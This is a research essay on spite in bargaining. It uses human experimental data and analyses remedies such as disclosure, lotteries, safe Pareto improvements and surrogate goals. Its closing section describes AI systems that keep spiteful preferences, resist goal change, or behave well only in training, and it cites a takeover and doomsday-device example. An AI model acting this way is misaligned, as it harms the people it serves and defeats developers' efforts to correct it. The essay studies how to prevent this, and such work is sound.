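Macé and colleagues' second reply doesn't depend on how opponents react. They expect their measures to matter most if alignment fails, meaning that developers fail to give the system the aims they intended. If such a system gets worse offers, its users don't lose what they would with an aligned one. This answers the objection only for misaligned systems, and Macé and colleagues claim only that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

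The strength of the objection also depends on how spiteful the system was to begin with. In the table above, reducing A's weight from 3 to one third raises its average payoff from 47.5 to 50, even though B adjusts its offer fully. A loses only when its weight is reduced further, from one third to zero, which lowers its average payoff to 45.

A system could also give up its spite and keep its bargaining position. B's offer depends on what A will refuse, and A could follow a rule of refusing anything below 50 without wanting B to lose. If B misread the rule, they would fight just as they would if A were spiteful. But A would not want to make the fight more destructive than necessary, or to harm B after they settled.

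## How spiteful people are, compared with the thresholds

In the earlier examples, a spite weight of 0.1 was enough to make someone give up 5 to destroy 50. If a fight cost both sides the same, someone would refuse an even split only with a weight above 1. Every settlement was ruled out only when the two sides' weights multiplied to at least 1. Experiments on bargaining and conflict show roughly where people's weights fall between these thresholds.

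### What a refused offer reveals

In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer gives up a share x of the pie to take 1 − x away from the proposer. Accepting would give the responder a utility of x − α(1 − x) and refusing gives zero, so the responder refuses only if

α ≥ x/(1 − x)

Someone who refuses 10 percent of the pie has a spite weight of at least 0.11. Refusing 20 percent implies a weight of at least 0.25, and refusing 40 percent at least 0.67. Accepting an offer sets an upper limit, so someone who accepts 20 percent has a weight of at most 0.25.

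Fehr and Schmidt, reviewing these experiments, report that responders refuse offers below 20 percent of the pie about 40 to 60 percent of the time. A responder needs a weight of at least 0.18 to refuse an offer of 15 percent, so about half of responders seem to have roughly that weight or more.

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of types to match the refusals in published ultimatum games, without estimating it statistically. In their distribution, 30 percent of people don't mind being behind, 30 percent mind it at a rate of 0.5, 30 percent at a rate of 1 and 10 percent at a rate of 4. Levine fitted three types to ultimatum games run by Alvin Roth and colleagues and to the last round of a centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass on a growing sum. The table shows both sets of results converted into spite weights. The last column gives the width of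 the bargaining range in the running example when two people of the same type meet.

| Fitted by | Share of people | Spite weight | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fehr and Schmidt | 30% | 0 | 20 |
| | 30% | 0.33 | 10 |
| | 30% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| | 10% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Levine | 28% | −0.29 | 36.3 |
| | 52% | 0.22 | 12.8 |
| | 20% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Fehr and Schmidt's weights apply only while a person is behind, and the settlement-range widths calculated from them assume that people compare what each side can expect on average. People who dislike inequality would also dislike a fight that leaves one side with everything, so they would be keener to settle than the table suggests.

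In Levine's fitted formula, a person's effective weight depends on both their own weight and the one they attribute to the opponent, which has a little under half as much influence. A responder in his middle group would normally accept 30 percent, because refusing it takes a weight of 0.43. But against a proposer whose weight is 0.9, the responder's effective weight rises from 0.22 to 0.43, so they are on the verge of refusing.

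No pair in either population has weights that multiply to 1. Two of Levine's most spiteful people come closest, with a product of 0.81. Such pairs would make up 4 percent of random pairs and could still settle, but only within a range about 1 wide. Nobody in either population would refuse an even split if the fight cost both sides the same. Levine's most spiteful fifth would refuse one if a fight cost them 10 and the other side 40, where the threshold is 0.25. They would even turn down the whole prize if a fight would cost the other side 150. In his population, 72 percent have a weight above 0.1, enough to carry out a threat that costs them a tenth of what it costs the other side.

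But neither model allows a weight of 1 or more, so neither could have produced such an estimate. The ultimatum game itself can reveal a weight above 1 only if a responder refuses more than half of the pie, and proposers seldom offer that much.

Most of these games also involve small sums. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) found that responders refused the same proportional offer less often when more money was at stake, and that refusals approached zero at the highest stakes. If people's spite weights also shrink in a war or a lawsuit, the figures fitted to these games are too high. But a leader who decides on a war may personally lose little from it, so the leader's own stakes can be smaller than they look.

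Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, applied a similar method to language models, estimating their dislike of inequality from their choices in an ultimatum game. An estimate of this kind can be converted to a spite weight as before. However, they found that most models did not behave consistently across settings, so a weight fitted in one game may be a poor guide to behavior in another. An ultimatum game also can't isolate generalized spite. Offering a model the chance to pay 1 to make a harmless opponent lose 4 would come closer.

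### When people can fight

In an ultimatum game, a player can destroy the money by refusing an offer but can't fight over it. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, had paired players each divide an endowment between producing income and fighting. If neither spent anything on fighting, both kept their endowments. Otherwise a lottery picked a winner, with each player's chance equal to their share of the total spent on fighting, and the winner decided how much of the loser's income to take. Two players who cared only about their own money and were indifferent to risk would each spend half of their endowment on fighting.

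Over ten rounds against changing opponents, 76 participants spent 63 percent on average, and winners took 98 percent of what losers had left. Spite could explain the extra spending. If the winner takes everything, a player's utility is what the two players have left, multiplied by (1 + α)p − α, where p is the player's chance of winning. Spending more raises p but leaves less to win. When these effects balance, two players with the same weight α each spend a fraction

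(1 + α)/2

of their endowment. Spending 63 percent corresponds to a weight of 0.26, about what it takes to refuse 20 percent of a pie.

People who dislike risk would also spend more, because the loser usually ends up with nothing. In a version without the lottery, where players' earnings were proportional to their spending, they spent 58 percent, which corresponds to a weight of 0.16. That weight is probably the better estimate, since a dislike of risk matters much less without the lottery.

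In the main version, spending rose from 52 percent in the first round to 72 percent in the tenth. By the formula, the spite weight would have grown from 0.04 to 0.43, which looks more like people reacting to one another than a fixed taste. Lacomba and colleagues found that players with the lower chance of winning raised their spending in the next round, while players with the higher chance did not cut theirs.

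In two further versions, with 64 and 66 participants, the loser could destroy income before the winner collected it. If the winner announces that they will take a fraction t, destroying all the income costs the loser 1 − t of it and the winner t. The loser therefore destroys it only if the loser's weight is at least (1 − t)/t, the same threshold as for refusing an offer of 1 − t. When announced rates were in the highest fifth, averaging 88 percent, losers destroyed 57 percent of their income on average. Destroying income at a rate of 88 percent requires a weight of at least about 0.14.

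Losers who had to decide before the winner chose a rate destroyed only 35 percent of their income, although winners in this version took 93 percent of what remained. If losers put a fixed weight on spite, these losers would have destroyed at least as much as those who decided after seeing the rate, since they had even less to lose. Part of the destruction therefore seems to be retribution for a demand already made. Even losers who destroyed income in advance may have been punishing the opponent for fighting at all.

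Players fought less when losers could destroy their income. Spending fell from 63 to 57 percent when losers had to decide first, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and to 46 percent when they could respond to the announced rate. In that last version, winners also lowered their rates to 65 percent on average, and players ended with 47 percent of their endowments, compared with 37 percent when losers could destroy nothing. When losers decided first, the destruction cancelled the savings, and players ended with 34 percent.

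Strangers avoided a fight in only 0.3 percent of rounds in the version without destruction. This is weak evidence of spite, because a selfish player would also attack an opponent who spent nothing. When people met the same opponent ten times, 13 of 38 pairs reached a lasting peace, and five of those began in the first round. The other eight reached peace only after a round in which one player spent nothing on fighting. When the winner of such a round took little, peace followed 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when the winner took a lot. Destroying income had no effect on whether a pair reached peace.

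Spite alone could explain the refusals in the earlier experiment by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields only if the weight on spite were 1, well above the estimates here. Lacomba and colleagues report that side payments significantly reduced conflict in a related experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, whether or not the agreements were binding. That fits with weights below 1, because people with such weights can refuse a rigid split and still agree once they can adjust the terms.

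### Conflicts between real groups

Wars and strikes involve groups, and people may weigh the other side's losses differently when they choose for their own group. Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, told 268 Americans that the researchers would donate $10 to an organization on each side of the abortion debate. In a series of choices, participants then either added $1 to the opposing side's donation or took between 10 cents and $10 from their own side's.

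The median participant was indifferent between adding $1 to the other side and taking $1.50 from their own. The average amount was $3.85, and 28 percent would give up their side's entire $10. If payoffs are counted for the group, the median corresponds to a spite weight of 1.5. Two sides with that weight would have no settlement that both preferred to fighting, because the product of their weights is 2.25, which is more than 1.

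Another of their experiments, with 1,190 people in the United States and Britain, shows that this reading is too simple. Some participants chose between adding $1 to their own side's donation and taking $1 from the other side's. Anyone with a spite weight above 1 would take the money from the other side, but 72.5 percent added it to their own. The rest chose between adding $1 to the other side's donation and taking $1 from their own side's. Anyone with a weight below 1 would add to the other side's, but 74 percent took it from their own. No fixed weight fits both majorities. Gershon and Fridman's explanation is that supporting a group expresses a person's values more strongly than opposing one, so people avoid supporting an opponent even when the alternative hurts their own side more.

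The difference matters in bargaining because a concession gives the other side something, while a fight takes something away. Suppose that in the running example each side puts a weight of 1.5 on what it concedes but only 0.5 on what the other loses in a fight. A's felt cost of fighting is then 5, and each unit it concedes hurts it by 2.5, so it concedes at most 2. The range runs from 48 to 52. It would disappear if both weights were 1.5. If a fight costs both sides the same and each puts a weight below 1 on the other's losses, reluctance to concede can't close the range by itself.

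Participants were also giving up the researchers' money, and their choices depended partly on what they thought their own side approved of. In another experiment, 39 percent chose to add to the opposing side's donation, but 58 percent did so when the researchers presented this as their own group's norm.

People treat the other side's organizations more harshly than its individual members. In *Reply to Kasper et al* (2023), Fridman and Gershon accept their critics' finding that most people would rather benefit an individual on the other side than harm one on their own. When they repeated their own experiment with organizations, only 33 percent chose to help the other side.

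Evidence from a violent conflict also suggests that people are fairly mild towards individuals. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025), people divided money between an unknown member of their own group and an unknown member of an opposing one, with nothing at stake for themselves. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring groups, 100 of 111 participants were classed as mainly favouring their own side and largely ignoring what the enemy got. So at most 11 were in the harshest category, which means giving up some of their own side's money to leave the enemy with less. Across all the samples, which included students, football fans and American partisans, at most 6 percent of the measurements fell into that category.

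The Nyangatom who lived near hostile groups were no harsher than those who lived several days' walk away, although 54 percent of those living nearby had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16 percent of those further away. Böhm and colleagues suggest that the people living further away may have perceived the conflict as just as intense.

Weaker hostility is more common. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) let people pay to benefit their own group and choose whether to help the opposing group too at no extra cost. When the groups differed on a moral question, 85 percent of those who contributed chose not to help the other side. Refusing free help takes only the slightest spite, so it doesn't show that these people would pay much to do harm.

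Surveys from long-running wars have come close to measuring a spite weight. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) adds a spite weight to Fearon's model and derives the same limits on a settlement as those above. Sticher calls the weight an "exchange rate" between the welfare of a person's own group and a loss to the enemy. She expects it to rise after a ceasefire violation and fall during a lasting truce, but the model does not specify its size.

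In *Considering Concessions*, Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz (2018) asked people in areas of Colombia affected by the war about a proposal to give those areas more political representation. Respondents stood to benefit from the proposal, but they were less willing to accept it when they read that the FARC, the guerrilla group fighting the government, had endorsed it. Spite may not be the only reason, since some may have taken the endorsement as a sign that the proposal was worse for them than it looked. The experiment also didn't measure how much respondents would give up to deny the FARC a gain.

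Even if most people's weights are low, a leader who depends on the most committed supporters may have to satisfy people with higher weights than the average participant in an experiment. Sticher argues that leaders who would personally prefer to settle may keep fighting because their key supporters object to concessions. Boehm, Fleiss and Rybnicek (2017) measured spiteful preferences around the 2016 Austrian presidential election and found more spite towards the opposing camp among people who identified strongly with their own.

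## Which ways of avoiding costly conflict still work against a spiteful party

At most of the spite weights that experiments suggest, both sides prefer some settlement to fighting, though the range of such settlements is often narrow. They can still fail to reach one if they hide information, distrust each other's promises or make incompatible commitments. Many proposed remedies remove the losses a fight would cause. A spiteful party counts the other side's losses as gains, so it may reject a remedy that a selfish party would accept.

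### Disclosure and binding agreements

Spite does little to weaken disclosure, because disclosure removes uncertainty without changing what either side would lose by fighting. In an earlier example, A had a spite weight of 1, only B knew what a fight would cost it, and no mediator could guarantee peace because every B would claim a low cost. If B can prove its cost, the two can always settle. They can agree on any share for A from 45 to 50 if B's cost is 0, and any share from 65 to 90 if it is 40. Bs with low costs gain by proving them, so A can infer a high cost from silence.

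Proof of spite helps in the same way. When one responder in three had a spite weight of 1 and A couldn't tell which ones, A demanded 70 and a third of disputes ended in a fight. If responders could prove their weights, A would demand 55 from the spiteful ones and 70 from the rest. Nobody would fight, and A's average payoff would rise from 60 to 65.

A party may refuse to prove its strength because the proof would also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also learn which of two places is open to a sneak attack. Suppose that attacking the right place gains the attacker 5 and costs the victim 20, while attacking the wrong one costs the attacker 10. A selfish attacker that has to guess stays away, because it would lose 2.5 on average.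 An attacker with a spite weight above 0.25 attacks anyway, so secrecy no longer protects the victim. Once the attacker knows the right place, attacking is worth 5 to it if it is selfish and 15 if its spite weight is 0.5, so a spiteful attacker has more reason to break a promise not to use the information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals a party's secrets only if the other party's device does the same and commits to the agreed outcome. If either party submits a different device, the other party punishes it and reveals nothing. They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure under that punishment.

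The proof doesn't assume that peace is better than fighting. Only the paper's war example assumes that fighting is costly to both countries. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one party better off without making another worse off, and the utilities can include spite. The devices therefore allow a settlement whenever the bargaining range is open. If αβ is 1 or more, fighting can itself be efficient, and two fully informed parties could agree to it.

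Computer programs that read each other's code could serve as the devices. Each program checks whether the other would disclose its private information and keep the agreement. With a small probability, it cooperates without checking, which stops the two from checking each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for this, and they present the approach as an ideal to work towards.

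### A lottery in place of the fight

Clifton suggests that parties who have disclosed their strength could hold a costless lottery that each wins with the same probability as the fight. Both selfish parties would accept, since they face the same odds and save the costs. A spiteful A also loses something, because B no longer pays its cost of fighting. A gains a from the change and misses αb, so it refuses the lottery when

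αb > a

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 40. If A's spite weight is above 0.25, A prefers fighting to a lottery with the same odds. But A would accept a lottery tilted far enough in its favour. With even odds in the fight and a spite weight of 1, A needs at least a 65 percent chance of winning the lottery, which matches the smallest share it would accept in a settlement. A selfish B would accept a lottery that gives A up to a 90 percent chance, because B expects only 10 from fighting, so any chance between 65 and 90 percent is acceptable to both.

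A lottery also works only if something binds the loser. Suppose A loses and B holds the whole prize. By fighting, A would raise its own expected payoff from 0 to 40 and cut B's from 100 to 10. A selfish A counts only its own gain of 40, but a spiteful A also counts part of B's loss of 90. The table shows the winning chance A needs and how large a penalty for breaking the agreement would keep A from fighting after a loss.

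| A's spite weight | Smallest winning chance A accepts | Penalty, if paid to B | Penalty, if paid to an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 56.7 | 85 |
| 1 | 65% | 65 | 130 |
| 3 | 77.5% | 77.5 | 310 |

Nobody needs to know the costs to use a lottery at the original odds, but to choose a tilted lottery that A will accept, B has to know A's spite weight and both sides' costs. If the costs are similar, B seldom needs to tilt the lottery, because A refuses the original odds only if its spite weight is above about 1.

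### Making a failed negotiation less destructive

Some remedies limit the damage from disagreement instead of trying to prevent it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes the rough idea as reducing the damage from conflict while bargaining as if that damage were unchanged. For example, two AI systems could agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate a war and honour the result.

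A simulated war is a lottery with the same odds as the real one, so a spiteful party may refuse it for the same reason. If a fallback leaves A better off by m and B better off by n than the fight it replaces, A prefers the fallback only if m > αn, and B only if n > βm. The agenda gives the example of a B that demands 80 percent of a successor system's values and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The fallback is for both sides to attempt a takeover without the device. Suppose this would be worth 60 to A and 20 to B, while the device would leave both with nothing. Then a B with a spite weight above one third would rather use the device.

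The parties could choose a fallback that saves B more, as long as αβ is below 1. But the agenda recommends safe Pareto improvements partly because they don't require the parties to agree on a fair division. With costs of 10 and 40 and a weight of 1, A must win the simulated war at least 65 percent of the time, and B will accept A winning up to 90 percent of the time. They would have to bargain over a point in that range, and that bargaining could fail too.

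*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) finds conditions under which each party would choose such an improvement for itself. According to the agenda, the paper's version leaves no party worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. Spite makes this guarantee less valuable. If each side of the running example demands 55, conceding leaves a party with 45, which is better than the 40 a selfish party expects from fighting. A party with a spite weight of 0.5 would rather fight than accept less than 46.7, so it gains nothing from a guarantee of 45.

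### Paying an outsider what the fight would have destroyed

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe a scheme that copes much better with spite, although they don't discuss spite. In one of their examples, two players of chicken would together end up 24 worse off if neither swerved than under any other outcome. Before playing, they sell an outsider the right to be paid 24 if this happens, and share the price. They then play a symbolic version of the game, in which each writes down a move. If neither has written "swerve", they avoid the real clash and pay the outsider the 24, with side payments between them that leave each exactly as badly off as the clash would have.

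Each player still sees the other lose everything it would have lost in a conflict. A spiteful player therefore gives up none of the satisfaction it would get from the other's losses, and it also gets part of the sale price.

The same method would work for A, which refused the lottery at the original odds. An outsider buys in advance the right to collect 10 from A and 40 from B after an even lottery. Both sides then face the same odds and losses as in the fight, but they also share the sale price. A prefers this to fighting if its share of the price is more than α times B's share, so if α is 1, A needs more than half. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players split the price equally, which would benefit both only if both weights were below 1.

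Their general result is that, given an outsider who will buy whenever the payments have a positive expected value, an improvement of this kind is impossible essentially only in constant-sum games, where the players' utilities always add up to the same total. They assume that players can transfer utility without loss. Payments between spiteful parties fit this assumption if we divide A's utility by 1 + α and B's by 1 + β, so that each unit paid raises one utility by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The two utilities then add up to

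(A's payoff + B's payoff) × (1 − αβ) / ((1 + α)(1 + β))

The second part is the factor by which spite narrows the bargaining range. When αβ equals 1, this factor is zero, the game is constant-sum and no improvement exists. When αβ is above 1, the only improvements again leave the parties poorer.

The scheme works only if the parties can turn their losses into payments. If B would lose lives in a fight, no outsider can buy those lives, and a party that wants B to suffer that particular loss won't accept B paying an equivalent amount instead.

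### Threatening something that doesn't matter

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines Alice, who wants money but values her life more. She adopts a new goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand her money by threatening to make the sphere. Ideally Alice responds as she would to a death threat, so Bob gets just as much money. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

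*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes ways to make language-model agents respond to both kinds of threat alike. It argues that surrogate goals don't harm the other party, unlike a commitment never to give in. That is true if the threatener only wants money. Carrying out the real threat is worth αh − k to A, where h is the harm to B and k is A's cost. If the surrogate costs A an amount s and does no real harm, A prefers it only if

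s < k − αh

If carrying out the real threat would cost a selfish A 5, A prefers any surrogate that costs less than 5. But if spite alone makes the real threat credible, the harm to B times A's spite weight (αh) is at least the cost to A (k), so A won't prefer even a surrogate that costs nothing. With a harm of 50, a cost of 5 and a weight of 0.5, A gains 20 by doing the harm and nothing by carrying out a free surrogate threat. If the surrogate costs anything, A also loses its leverage, since B knows that A has no reason to carry it out after a refusal.

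A mildly spiteful threatener might still accept the swap. The earlier A, with a spite weight of 0.06 and 2 of reputation at stake, would lose 2 overall by doing the harm, before counting its reputation. It prefers any surrogate threat that it would lose less than 2 by carrying out, and its reputation makes the surrogate threat credible too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda doesn't consider threateners that value the harm itself. It argues that a surrogate threat makes both sides better off when the threatener loses less by carrying it out than by carrying out the real one, and suggests that targets could reward threateners for switching by giving in to surrogate threats that reduce this loss by some ratio. This compensates a threatener only by reducing its losses. Even losing nothing would not be enough for the A that gains 20 from the real harm.

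B could instead pay A 13.3, which would again be enough. But the sphere then serves no purpose, because B is paying A not to do the harm. Like any other victim, B needs assurance that A will not do the harm anyway, such as a payment that A forfeits if it does.

B also has to know how much to pay. If it wrongly thinks A's spite weight is 0.2, it will offer about 4.2, and A will refuse. If it offers every threatener 13.3, selfish threateners have a reason to pose as spiteful. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a similar difficulty without spite, in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, for instance because of how third parties would react. According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, one attraction of surrogate goals is that nobody needs to assess the underlying bargaining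 position. That advantage disappears once B has to work out A's spite.

Baumann wants surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive as before, because a threatener that loses by the change has reason to punish the target for it, and would aim at the original goal. A spiteful threatener may not need to punish anyone, since it can ignore the surrogate and threaten the original goal. The surrogate then probably does no harm, because the target still cares about the original goal and responds as it would have without the surrogate. Baumann makes this point about threateners that don't believe the target has changed its goals. But Baumann also suggests picking a surrogate so that the target would secretly welcome the threat being carried out, which makes the swap even less attractive to a spiteful threatener. If carrying out the threat made B better off by 20, an A with a spite weight of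 0.5 would count that as a loss of 10.

These results assume that A cares about B's material losses, whereas Macé and colleagues define spite as aimed at B's preferences. If Alice really comes to hate platinum spheres, making one frustrates her, so a threatener with this kind of spite might accept the swap. But Alice would have to change what she wants. The agenda says that a target could instead adopt a policy of responding to surrogate threats without broadly changing its preferences. The threatener would then have little to frustrate. An AI agent with a surrogate goal may also be acting for people who don't share that goal. If the threatener is spiteful towards those people, making a sphere would not satisfy its spite.

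A 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, leaves out private information and imperfect credibility because its author doesn't expect them to change which remedies, such as safe Pareto improvements, look most promising. Spite could change this. It weakens disclosure and payments to outsiders only a little, but it weakens simulated wars and surrogate threats much more.

### Why work on AI conflict singles out spite

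An AI system that does worse when others misunderstand it has a reason to get better at disclosing facts and making binding promises, but a spiteful system has no similar reason to give up its spite, because by its own standards it would be worse off if its opponents did better.

Macé and colleagues make a related argument for trying to prevent spite during training. They expect an AI system's preferences to be "stickier" than the rest of its behaviour, since agents generally try to preserve their preferences. Making a system less spiteful early on might therefore have a lasting effect, even if developers fail to give it the aims they intended. By the same reasoning, any spite left after training would be hard to remove.

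Spite could lead AI systems into destructive conflicts, which would matter to people if at least one of the systems served human aims. It could also keep systems that serve human aims from forming alliances against systems that don't. Even without conflict, a spiteful system might create suffering because it values suffering.

Training could produce spite even without rewarding systems for outscoring rivals, because a system that learns from people might copy their taste for revenge. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely have a general wish to do serious harm to others, while the wish to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere. Human examples are therefore more likely to teach vengefulness, the kind of spite that can make extortion work, than generalized spite.

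Training could also leave extreme punishment untested. If systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever, none of them betrays another during training, so the punishment never happens and training can't correct it. It might then appear for the first time in a real dispute.

Proposed measures include replacing zero-sum games in training, filtering out vengeful examples, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that training can penalize it. Developers would still want an AI system to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they need tests that distinguish punishing to deter from enjoying the harm.

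Macé and colleagues aren't confident that any of this would reduce spite in a misaligned system. They consider two accounts of how training shapes a system's goals. In the first, a system picks up rough aims early in training, and some later develop into its final goal. Developers would then have to predict which early aims a training method produces and how these turn into the final goal. In the second, the goal depends only on what the training rewards and which solutions neural networks tend to find, whatever path training takes. Choosing rewards that don't favour harming others could then help, unless the system tends to learn some unrelated goal and behave well only during training.

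Evidence from current models doesn't settle which account is right. Ross, Kim and Lo found that language models made inconsistent choices, which suggests that many of them had no stable spite weight to remove. Later systems could develop one.

Macé and colleagues therefore think spite deserves some of their effort, partly because some of the measures may take few resources and be easy for developers to accept. They would drop the work on early aims if research showed that those aims don't predictably affect a system's final goal. They would also give spite less priority if developers turned out to be unlikely to train systems in ways that encourage it.
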